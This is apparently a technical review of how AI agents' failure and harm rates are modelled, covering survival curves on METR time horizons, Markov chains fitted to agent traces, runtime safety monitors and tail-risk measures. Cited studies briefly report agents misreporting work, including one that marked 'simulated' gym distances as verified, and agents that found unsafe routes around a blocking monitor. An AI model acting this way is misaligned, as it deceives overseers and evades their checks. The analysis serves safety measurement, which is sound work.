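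Newer models had lower hazard rates at every task length, but k hardly changed as models improved. If that pattern holds, progress stretches the whole survival curve without making its shape more like the human one. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated k was similar to that of other agents, because its long 50% horizon and unremarkable 80% horizon should indicate a low, human-like k. Estimates for individual models are noisy, so this mismatch may mean little.

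### Longer tasks or harder ones

METR's own curve is a log-logistic, which has the form:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^b)

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a reason to expect it. A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and the hardest subtask may decide the outcome. In the model, the task and the agent each get a set of random numbers. The size of the task's set is proportional to the task's length, and the size of the agent's set reflects its ability. The agent succeeds if the largest number overall is one of its own. If the task has n numbers and the agent has m, each of the n + m is equally likely to be the largest, so the agent succeeds with probability m/(m + n). As a function of task length, this is the log-logistic with b = 1.

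Hilton's fits gave b between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, and 0.56 for people. Most values are a little below 1, which Hilton attributes to errors in the human times that flatten the curve. Hilton accepts that his own model leaves out failures on easier subtasks, just as the constant-rate model leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord replied that it would be more natural to model the agent as facing the subtasks one by one, each with its own difficulty, and called the constant rate a first approximation that something better would eventually replace.

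The two explanations have different practical consequences. If failures accumulate with length, a person who checks and corrects the work every hour can keep a long task on course. If one very hard subtask causes the failure, hourly checks help only if that person can do the hard part.

### What a 27-hour horizon implies

Three curves that all pass through 50% at 27 hours diverge elsewhere:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 270-hour task |
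|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 6% |
| Log-logistic, b = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 9% |

Under the constant rate, the 99% horizon is 27 hours × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), a factor of 0.0145, or about 23 minutes. Under the Weibull, that factor is raised to the power 1/0.6, giving 0.00086 and a horizon of about a minute and a half. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the shapes stay fixed, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in about 22 months under the constant rate and in about three years under the Weibull.

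According to Ord, the log-logistic fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is about twenty times as long. (The table shows a smaller gap because it uses round values for k and b.) Before considering the data, Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

The human figures give reason to distrust the Weibull for short tasks. With k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it implies that skilled professionals fail 1% of tasks that take 0.06 seconds. The log-logistic with Hilton's human slope implies the same failure rate for tasks of about 1.5 seconds, which is also implausible, but less so.

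More data on short tasks could help decide between the curves. On 16-minute tasks, the log-logistic in the table implies a failure rate of 1% and the Weibull 4.3%, so the expected number of failures in 300 unrelated tasks would be 3 under the log-logistic and 13 under the Weibull. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because broken tasks would distort the results. If 2% of those 300 tasks were impossible to complete, they would add six failures that had nothing to do with the agent.

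Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Two of the three 99% horizons in the table fall in that range, so a tiny change in the success rate shifts them a long way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would put the 50% horizon of 27 hours anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time is more robust and changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

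### Falling average risk without safer runs

The average hazard rate can fall from step to step even if no run gets safer, because the riskier runs tend to fail early and drop out of the average. A falling rate is therefore not enough to show that runs become safer as they go on, perhaps because the agent has understood the task. Suppose half of all runs are on easy tasks, with a constant hazard rate of 1% per step, and half are on hard tasks, with a constant 10%. The average hazard rate at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the easy runs but only 12% of the hard ones are still going, so the average at the next step is 2.2%. After 50 steps, almost all the surviving runs are easy, and the average is 1.1%.

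In general, the average hazard rate at time t weights each kind of task by the runs of that kind that survive:

h(t) = Σ wᵢSᵢ(t)hᵢ / Σ wᵢSᵢ(t)

Here wᵢ is the share of kind i at the start. If each hᵢ is constant, h(t) falls whenever the survivors still differ in risk. If the constant rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, S(t) is exactly 1/(1 + t/T₅₀), which is Hilton's curve. Hilton's curve can therefore come from either a single hardest subtask or a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, so we cannot tell from a good fit which mechanism is at work.

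Ord raised the possibility of a mixture in 2025, and METR has evidence for it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each of these tasks had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of them would give the same result all six times.

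Researchers disagree about how much this spread lowers the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a model in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. A METR researcher replied that METR's simpler curve already reflects the mix of easy and hard tasks. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's. One likely cause of the difference is that the reanalysis includes tasks with no measured human time. The statistician recalls that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had been timed.

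If we know only that a run has lasted 50 steps, the lower average hazard rate is the right forecast whatever the mechanism, but the mechanism matters when the mix of tasks changes. If the company in the example hands its easy tasks to a cheaper program, the agent's average hazard rate rises back to 10% per step and stays there.

METR's data cannot show how risk changes within a run, because they record whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong. The time axis orders different tasks from short to long. Reading it as the progress of a single run assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a one-hour task.

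### An experiment that recorded when runs failed

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded the step at which each run failed. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one sweet now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a reward twice as large. The researchers varied the persona in the prompt, whether agents saw what others did, and whether they had to question themselves before acting. This gave 64 combinations and 84,540 runs on eight models, all now more than a year old.

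They counted runs that waited to the end as right-censored and fitted a discrete-time hazard model. This is a logistic regression with one row of data for every step of every run:

ln(h/(1 − h)) = αₜ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each step has its own baseline αₜ, so the researchers did not have to choose a shape such as the Weibull. Each x marks a condition, and e^β is the factor by which that condition multiplies the odds of a claim at any step. The factor was 8.65 for a child persona compared with an adult one. If the adult's hazard rate were 0.5% per step, the child's would be 4.2%, and the chance of waiting through all 20 steps would fall from 90% to 43%. A persona with a neutral attitude to sweets had about a quarter of the odds of one that craved them. Seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference, and requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds by 10%.

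About one run in six ended in an early claim. The overall hazard rate peaked at 6.2% at the start and then stayed low, but individual models differed. GPT-4o mini's rate stayed low for almost the whole run, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's peaked in the first few steps. Llama 3.1 8B's peaked early and rose again near the end, a pattern a Weibull curve cannot reproduce because its hazard rate cannot fall and then rise. When the researchers removed the personas, the early peak shrank and the curves flattened, so part of the overall decline came from mixing impatient personas with patient ones.

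Agents broke no rule by claiming the reward, and an agent told to be a child who craves sweets may have been playing its part. The rates are therefore poor evidence of how often agents break commitments at work. The method is more useful. Testers could log the step at which each forbidden action occurs and fit the same regression, with task type, tools and permissions as the conditions.

### From task failure to harmful acts

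A 99% horizon of 23 minutes means that an agent is expected to fail 1% of tasks that long, but not that it does damage in 1% of them. To estimate harm, analysts have to count a specific event, such as an irreversible deletion, instead of task failure, and look for it in every run, including those that reach the goal.

Estimates of harm also need a different measure of length. Human working time is a rough guide to difficulty, but the chance of harm depends on how many opportunities the agent has to cause it. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may result from trouble as well as cause it. They also count changes to outside systems separately from turns and time. For estimating harm, these changes are a better unit than minutes or steps; the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner made only two of them.

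The survival curve also depends on whether a failure is dated by the original error or by its visible symptom. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median gap between the two was 67% of the run. A curve based on symptoms would place most of the danger late in the run, and a company that relied on it would schedule its checks after the errors had already happened.

Runs also end for reasons other than harm. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful act at each step and a 2% chance of finishing or giving up. The chance that it does harm before the run ends is 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or 4.8%. A Kaplan-Meier curve that treats finished runs as censored instead estimates how likely harm would be if runs never ended, which is 9.5% by step 100 and 63% by step 1,000. If the developer makes the agent more persistent, so that it finishes or gives up at only 0.5% of steps, the chance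 of harm per run rises to 17% although the hazard rate has not changed.

A run may also continue after a harmful act and cause more harm, or the agent may repair the damage, so the model must allow movement in both directions between sound and faulty states. METR can fit its curves only because agents fail many of its tasks. If a thousand test runs contain no harmful act, testers have no curve to fit and can only put an upper limit on the rate of such acts.

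## Markov models fitted to records of agent behaviour

A Markov chain can represent an agent that makes a mistake, corrects it and later makes another, whereas a survival curve ends at the first failure. The chain has a list of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of which state comes next. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the agent got there. Analysts can estimate them from records of past runs, then calculate how many runs will end in failure and how much that number would fall if the agent were more likely to recover from mistakes.

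### From trajectories to a chain

The analyst gives each step of every run a label from a short list. For each label, the analyst then counts how often each label comes next, and the resulting proportions are the estimated transition probabilities. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) uses labels such as planning, exploring, executing and verifying for 347 recorded runs. In those runs, 68% of executing steps were followed by another executing step, and only 2.1% by a verifying step.

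Small samples produce zeros. Suppose a company's records contain 93 steps at which the agent was editing a shared folder, and none of them led straight to a failure. The observed proportion is zero, but such a failure is presumably possible. Laplace smoothing deals with this by adding one to the count of every possible move. If there are m labels and a run can end in success or failure, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is:

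P(i → j) = (cᵢⱼ + 1)/(cᵢ + m + 2)

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, and cᵢ is the total number of recorded moves from i. With five labels, the estimated chance that an editing step leads to failure becomes 1/100.

Success and failure are absorbing states, which a run never leaves. If an operator stops a run early, the analyst counts its moves up to that point but records no ending. The recorded endings also need checking. Among 58 runs of one multi-agent system, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which a content filter had shut down the coordinating model. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no model had written. A chain fitted to such records would link the failure to whatever the models happened to be doing at the time.

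### The fundamental matrix

Let the matrix Q hold the probabilities of moving between the states that a run can still leave, and let R hold the probabilities of moving from those states to each ending. The entries of Q² are the probabilities of moving from one state to another in exactly two steps, those of Q³ in three, and so on. Adding them up gives the average number of steps that a run will spend in each state before it ends:

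N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

The identity matrix I counts the starting step. The second equality holds because multiplying the sum by (I − Q) cancels every term except I, provided every run eventually ends. N is called the fundamental matrix.

A run that fails must do so from some particular state. The chance of failing from that state is the average number of steps spent there multiplied by the chance of failure at each such step. Adding this up over all the states gives the chance of each ending:

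B = NR

For a run limited to d steps, the corresponding formula is (I − Q^d)NR.

### How much recovery matters

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of recovery with three states. The agent is clean, deviated (something is wrong but no lasting failure has happened yet) or failed. A clean agent has a 3% chance of deviating at each step, and a deviated agent has a 5% chance of failing and a chance r of recovering:

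| From | To clean | To deviated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Deviated | r | 95% − r | 5% |
| Failed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the agent never recovers, it has an 11% chance of reaching step 100 without failing. This combines a 4.8% chance that it has never deviated (0.97¹⁰⁰) and a 6.2% chance that it has deviated but not yet failed. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after a deviation (r = 25%), its chance of survival rises to 64%. To match that without recovery, it would have to deviate on fewer than 0.6% of steps, about a fifth as often.

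In this model every agent fails in the end, because failure is the only absorbing state. Real runs also finish. Suppose that the agent has a 2% chance of finishing at each step, whether it is clean or deviated, and that r is 25%. Then, with the clean state first and the deviated state second:

I − Q = [0.05, −0.03; −0.25, 0.32]

N = [37.6, 3.5; 29.4, 5.9]

A run that starts clean therefore spends an average of 3.5 steps in the deviated state. Each of those steps has a 5% chance of failure, so about 18% of runs fail. Another 7% finish with the error still in place, and a simple count of finished runs would not distinguish them from clean ones. Without recovery, the average run spends 8.6 steps in the deviated state, and 43% of runs fail.

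The 3%, 5% and 25% figures are illustrative. Wang and colleagues' study can't supply real values because all 95 of its runs failed, but it does show how recovery fails. Most of the errors arose early. In 34 runs, the error entered while agents were carrying out actions, and in 24 while they were deliberating. In another 13, it was there from the outset, usually because a managing agent had given its team a garbled or substituted task. In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first affected the agents' own plans or beliefs rather than anything in the outside world.

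The agents usually had access to the evidence they didn't use. In 41 runs, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. One agent, asked to verify distances to some gyms, noted that they were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the error. They typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

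This suggests a "retry" label is a poor sign of recovery. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

### Testing whether a chain fits

An analyst can fit a Markov chain to any set of labelled runs, even if the runs don't behave like one. TraceToChain, the software introduced in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), therefore tests the fit before it reports a result. It describes each step by features such as the tool used and whether there was an error, groups similar steps into states, and estimates the transition probabilities with the smoothing formula above.

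The software accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the present state is known. The software fits another chain that also uses the previous state, and compares the two by the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L), where L is the probability that the chain gives to the recorded moves and k is its number of parameters. A lower AIC is better, so the longer memory has to improve the predictions enough to justify the extra parameters. The second test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps to success.

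Both the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the AIC test were needed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test accepted all 15 sets of runs simulated from a process with a longer memory, but the AIC test rejected them all. The combined test also accepted all 30 sets that came from a true Markov chain.

To check the predictions, they simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent designs, fitted a chain to half and compared it with the other half. The predicted chance of success by a given step was never more than 5.3 percentage points out. However, the runs came from known Markov chains with some noise added. The experiment therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain from runs that one generated, but not that real agents behave like Markov chains. They acknowledge this and leave tests on raw benchmark runs to future work.

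### Warnings during a run

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses a fitted Markov chain to warn of danger while an agent is working. It describes the agent's situation with a few true-or-false facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each possible combination is a state, and a domain expert decides which states are unsafe. ProbGuard counts transitions in past runs and smooths only those that could happen, which excludes, for example, a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

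At each step, the monitor works out the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from where it is now. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In tests with a household agent based on GPT-4o mini, an old model, the results were:

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
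| Stops the run below a 50% chance of staying safe | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the run below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Adds a warning below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented almost all unsafe behaviour, but it also prevented most of the work. Warnings were a better compromise.

Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The longest warning time was 15.84 seconds, but three of the seven were under a second, including one of only 0.01 seconds. With a threshold of 70%, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised a false alarm on every safe drive, so the longer warning time is little evidence of better prediction.

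The chains were fitted to just 30 runs per scenario or task. Wang and Wei calculated that between 185 and 1,016 runs would be needed for 95% confidence that the estimated probability was within ten percentage points of the truth. That margin would be accurate enough for a household agent that behaves unsafely in 40% of runs, but too wide to be useful for one that does so in one run in a thousand. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next.

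Adding a monitor also changes the behaviour that the chain describes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that monitoring during a run was the most mature way to enforce safety rules, although its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches. In one study it cites, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A chain fitted to runs without a monitor would not predict those routes. The review rates most of the field's main findings at its lowest level of certainty, so the percentages may change a good deal with further studies.

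### When users and attackers make choices

A fitted chain averages over whatever users and attackers did in the recorded runs. That average is misleading if a future attacker looks for the agent's weak points. A Markov decision process separates choices from chance. Each state has a set of available actions, and each action has its own transition probabilities. Once a policy fixes the choice in each state, the process becomes an ordinary Markov chain.

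Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, set out how to find the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies. Let V(s) be the highest probability of failure from state s. It is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 if it has finished safely. For every other state:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

A computer can set the unknown values to zero, then apply the equation repeatedly until they settle. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest probability of failure.

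The chooser is usually the agent, but an analyst can also give choices to people or to the surroundings. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of finishing, suppose a user can review the agent's work, which gives a deviated agent its 25% chance of recovery. Without a review it has none. Suppose also that an attacker can plant misleading documents, which raise the chance of deviating from 3% to 10% per step. The share of runs that fail is then:

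| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| User reviews | 18% | 37% |
| User does not review | 43% | 60% |

The minimum risk is 18% and the maximum is 60%, even if the user and the attacker change what they do during the run. If the company can guarantee reviews but can't control the attacker, it should plan for a risk of 37%.

Programs called probabilistic model checkers do these calculations for much larger models. They take a model and a precise question, such as whether the chance of a collision is at most 1%, or whether the agent has at least a 99% chance of reaching its goal without a collision. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that Storm, a widely used checker, calculates the probability over the whole chain, whereas a simulation estimates it from a sample of paths. The answer is accurate for the model to within a small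 numerical error, but it will be wrong for the real agent if the fitted transition probabilities are wrong.

Storm can handle models that give each transition probability as a range when its exact value is uncertain, and models in which the decision-maker cannot fully observe the state (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). Safeguards, such as two filters for confidential messages, may also fail together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the chance of a violation that hold whatever the correlation between such checks.

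Researchers have begun to apply model checkers to language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model as a policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. This assumption makes model checking possible, but it excludes the conversation history most working agents rely on. *TriCEGAR* (2026) automatically builds a Markov decision process from an agent's logs and calculates bounds such as the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. Both of these bounds describe the best case, but a company protecting against an attacker needs the highest probability of failure.

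### Labels that hide differences

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) show that a chain can be badly misleading if its labels are too coarse. They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated office and computing tasks. At each step they rated the agent's situation as safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated, based on the data it had read, the tools it had used and whether its actions were reversible. The pooled chain gave an agent at the mild level a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, but an agent at the critical level only a 30% chance.

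The order is backwards because different tasks contributed to the two levels. Mild states occurred mostly in tasks that involved writing to people, and all 100 runs of these tasks ended in a violation. In them, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance was below 5% at every level.

Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate Markov chain to each type of task. A monitor based on these chains caught 94.7% of the violations in 72 test runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. But by the study's own counts, flagging every communication and data-handling run would have caught 97% of violations across the whole dataset, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs. The chains may help to time a warning, but they detect violations hardly better than the type of task alone does.

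The label "violated" is also doubtful, because an agent received it for sending an email after reading sensitive data, even if it had removed the sensitive parts first. The study's finding that every agent will eventually commit a violation follows from the design of the chain, which has no state for finishing the task. Dhodapkar and Pishori say that the useful figure is the risk within the expected length of a task.

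*Measuring the Unmeasurable* offers a simple check for hidden differences between runs. If an agent succeeds 72% of the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts in a row should all succeed 19% of the time. If this happens much more often, some tasks are probably easy and others hard, and a single Markov chain should not be used to model them all.

### Agents that remember

An agent's next step can depend on its whole history. In the chat case, a reply was quite possible just after the agent sent its question but very unlikely after 80 turns of silence. A simple Markov chain would label both steps "waiting" and give them the same chance of a reply.

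A statistical test on the SafetyDrift runs rejected the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. Including the previous state raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%, but did not improve the monitor's detection of violations.

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, model an agent as a control program with an explicit memory, which may be a limited buffer or an external store that it can read and write. If the state includes the memory's contents, the next step again depends only on the present state, but few states would then occur often enough to estimate their transition probabilities. Even adding just one earlier step to the state raises the number of possible transitions among ten labels from 100 to 1,000.

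Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use the data to determine which parts of the history matter. Their method starts with a tree of all the recorded sequences and merges points from which the runs continued in similar ways. They applied it to an agent that tries to break into test computers. In the chain fitted to 20 runs on one machine, after finding a usable flaw, the agent took control immediately in 30% of cases and explored further in the rest. With so few runs, however, the method can easily merge two situations that differ only in a rare outcome.

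### Failures that no run contains

A fitted chain gives zero probability to anything the agent has never done, such as emailing a customer database to an outsider, unless the analyst adds that state by hand. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose measuring a workflow's "blind-spot mass", which reflects how much of it passes through states with too few records to support an estimate. This can show a company where it needs more data, but not how dangerous those states are.

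Smoothing replaces the zero with a number that depends mainly on how many steps were recorded, and little on the agent. In the shared-folder example, 93 harmless editing steps gave an estimated failure rate of 1% per step. If a typical run contains three such steps, the chain predicts that about 3% of runs will fail at one of them. With 9,993 harmless steps, the same formula would give 0.01% per step and 0.03% of runs. The estimate falls a hundredfold because the company has collected more records, and it would fall just as far whether the true rate was one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion.

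## Expected loss, tail risk and worst cases

In a Markov chain with a single "failed" state, a misfiled letter and a wiped archive are the same event. If each failure is assigned a loss, an agent has a distribution of possible losses. A company choosing between two agents has to reduce each distribution to something it can compare, and which agent looks better can depend on the measure it uses.

Suppose a steady agent loses €1,000 in every run, while an erratic one loses €100,000 in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest. Both lose €1,000 per run on average. Over its worst 5% of runs, the steady agent still loses €1,000 per run, but the erratic agent loses an average of €20,000, because one-fifth of those runs lose €100,000 and the others lose nothing.

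### Five measures

Let L be the loss in a run and α the fraction of runs that counts as the tail, here 5%.

| Measure | Definition | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | E[L], the sum of each loss times its probability | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of crossing a limit | P(L > ℓ), here with ℓ = 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Value at risk (VaR) | Smallest z for which P(L > z) ≤ α | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average loss over the worst fraction α of runs | 1 | 20 |
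| Worst-case loss | Largest possible loss | 1 | 100 |

Value at risk (VaR) makes the erratic agent look safer because it ignores the size of any loss beyond the threshold. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give an example in which VaR at the 30% level rates a 20% chance of losing ten billion as less risky than a 20% chance of losing 3, because a more ordinary loss is 1.99 in the first case and 2 in the second. Judging an agent by its worst case gives extreme losses too much weight. They note that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". For any agent that can delete files, the worst case is that it deletes them all, however unlikely that is.

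CVaR lies between these extremes. It equals the expected loss when α is 100% and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. In general, it is a weighted average of VaR and the losses above it, as Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist explain in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*. For the erratic agent, losses of 100 make up one-fifth of the tail and the VaR of 0 makes up the rest, so its CVaR is 20. CVaR is often described as the average of only the losses above VaR, which would give 100 here.

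Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that does not require VaR to be known first:

CVaR(L) = min over τ of { τ + E[max(L − τ, 0)]/α }

We can think of τ as a reserve that the company sets aside, with a penalty of 1/α for each unit of expected loss that the reserve doesn't cover. For the erratic agent, a reserve of 0 gives 0.01 × 100/0.05 = 20, and a reserve of 10 gives 10 + 0.01 × 90/0.05 = 28. The minimum is 20, at a reserve of 0, which is the VaR. With recorded runs, the analyst replaces the expectation with an average over the records and solves the problem by linear programming.

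### Coherent measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure ρ should have. Majumdar and Pavone interpret ρ as the deposit that a regulator would demand before a robot could start work:

- Monotonicity: if one agent never loses more than another in the same circumstances, its deposit is no larger.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of c raises the deposit by c.
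- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two agents together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, or ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

Expected loss, CVaR and the worst case have all four properties of a coherent risk measure. VaR lacks subadditivity, so the VaR of two agents together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two agents each have an independent 4% chance of losing 100. At the 5% level, each has a VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. If the required deposit equalled VaR, a company could avoid it by registering the agents separately. If the deposit equalled CVaR, the company would have to deposit 80 for each agent registered separately, or about 103 for the pair registered together.

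Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four, since a loss ten times as large may be much more than ten times as bad if it bankrupts the company.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

Sequences create a further problem, which *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) illustrates with a two-step choice. In a version for an AI agent, 90% of runs go smoothly and gain 2. The other 10% hit an obstacle. The agent can then stop, for a gain of 0, or attempt a repair, which gains 1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 2. The company judges plans by the average result over the worst 10% of runs.

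At the start, the worst 10% are the runs that hit the obstacle. They average 0 if the agent stops and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if it attempts the repair, so the company approves the repair. Once the agent reaches the obstacle, however, the worst 10% of possible repair outcomes are failures, with a result of −2. The same rule now favours stopping, even though the plan allowed for the obstacle. This reversal, called time inconsistency, arises because 10% of the runs that hit the obstacle is only 1% of all runs, so the rule has become stricter. A monitor that reapplied the rule at every step would stop repairs that the company had approved.

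One solution is to keep judging the plan from its starting point. The tail level at the obstacle then rises from 10% to 100%, so the agent compares plain averages and attempts the repair. But this can look reckless. In a simulation by Gagne and Dayan, such an agent kept heading for its goal along the edge of a lava pit. An agent that started there with the same 18% tail level would have turned back.

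The other solution is a nested, or dynamic, risk measure. It works backwards from the last step and applies the measure again at each one:

ρ(L₁ + ρ(L₂ + ρ(L₃ + …)))

In the example, the nested measure values the repair at −2 and stopping at 0, so the agent plans to stop and does stop. But caution compounds with each nested step. CVaR at 10% can weight an outcome at up to ten times its real probability, so three nested steps can weight it at up to a thousand times. Nesting therefore most exaggerates harms that require several unlikely steps in a row. In an extended version of the example, the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 that would have a one-in-a-thousand chance even after the obstacle.

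Nested figures are also hard to interpret because a tail average of tail averages does not describe any particular share of runs. The unnested figure, such as the average loss over the worst 5% of runs, is easy to check against records. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that almost no nested measure depends only on the distribution of the total loss, so two agents with identical losses per run can receive different scores. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, note that among coherent measures that do depend only on that distribution, only the expectation and the worst case give the same answer whether nested or applied once. The unnested CVaR is therefore more useful for comparing agents before release, provided the company also decides whether agents may abandon a plan midway.

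### Tail risk in Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process can include risk as a constraint or as the objective. If R is the benefit of a run, C its total cost and d a budget, the usual constrained problem is to maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d. A tail constraint requires CVaR(C) ≤ d instead. To make risk the objective, the analyst can look for the policy that minimises CVaR(C).

Either version complicates the calculation, because the best action no longer depends only on the present state. If a run has already lost a lot, it is in the tail and any further loss raises the CVaR, whereas a small loss may not affect the CVaR if the run has lost nothing so far. Analysts usually handle this by adding information such as the loss so far to the state, as *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) describes. For any fixed τ, minimising E[max(C − τ, 0)] is then an ordinary decision-process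 problem, and the analyst searches for the best τ.

A popular shortcut instead tracks the current tail level, which changed from 10% to 100% above. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that this shortcut can lead to a bad action, with no upper limit on the error. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) then proved that under this approach there may be no single policy that is best for every starting tail level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution that users need.

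*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a tail constraint to language-model agents. The state includes the accumulated safety cost, and all the steps share one budget. Before each step, the system samples possible outcomes and checks whether their tail risk fits within the remaining budget, so an agent is more restricted after a risky start. But the check covers only the safety cost of the next step, so it can approve a step that has a low safety cost itself but leads to a dangerous situation.

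### Two experiments

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested simulated robots trained with five standard methods that limit average cost. The robots had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per run. They ran each trained policy 100 times and averaged the ten runs with the highest cost. Across three navigation tasks, these tail averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the mean alone would have been enough to reject them. The exception had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but a tail average of 139.

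Stricter constraints did not solve the problem. On one navigation task, four families of methods drove the robots' performance towards zero while the tail average stayed above about 130. On three of four walking and running tasks, where the cost came from exceeding a speed limit, one method kept the tail within budget in every training run. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that controlling the tail depends on whether an agent can often produce runs that are both safe and successful. In one navigation task, only 7% of runs were safe. Each estimate uses ten tail runs, and most results come from three training runs, so the broad contrast is more reliable than the exact ratios.

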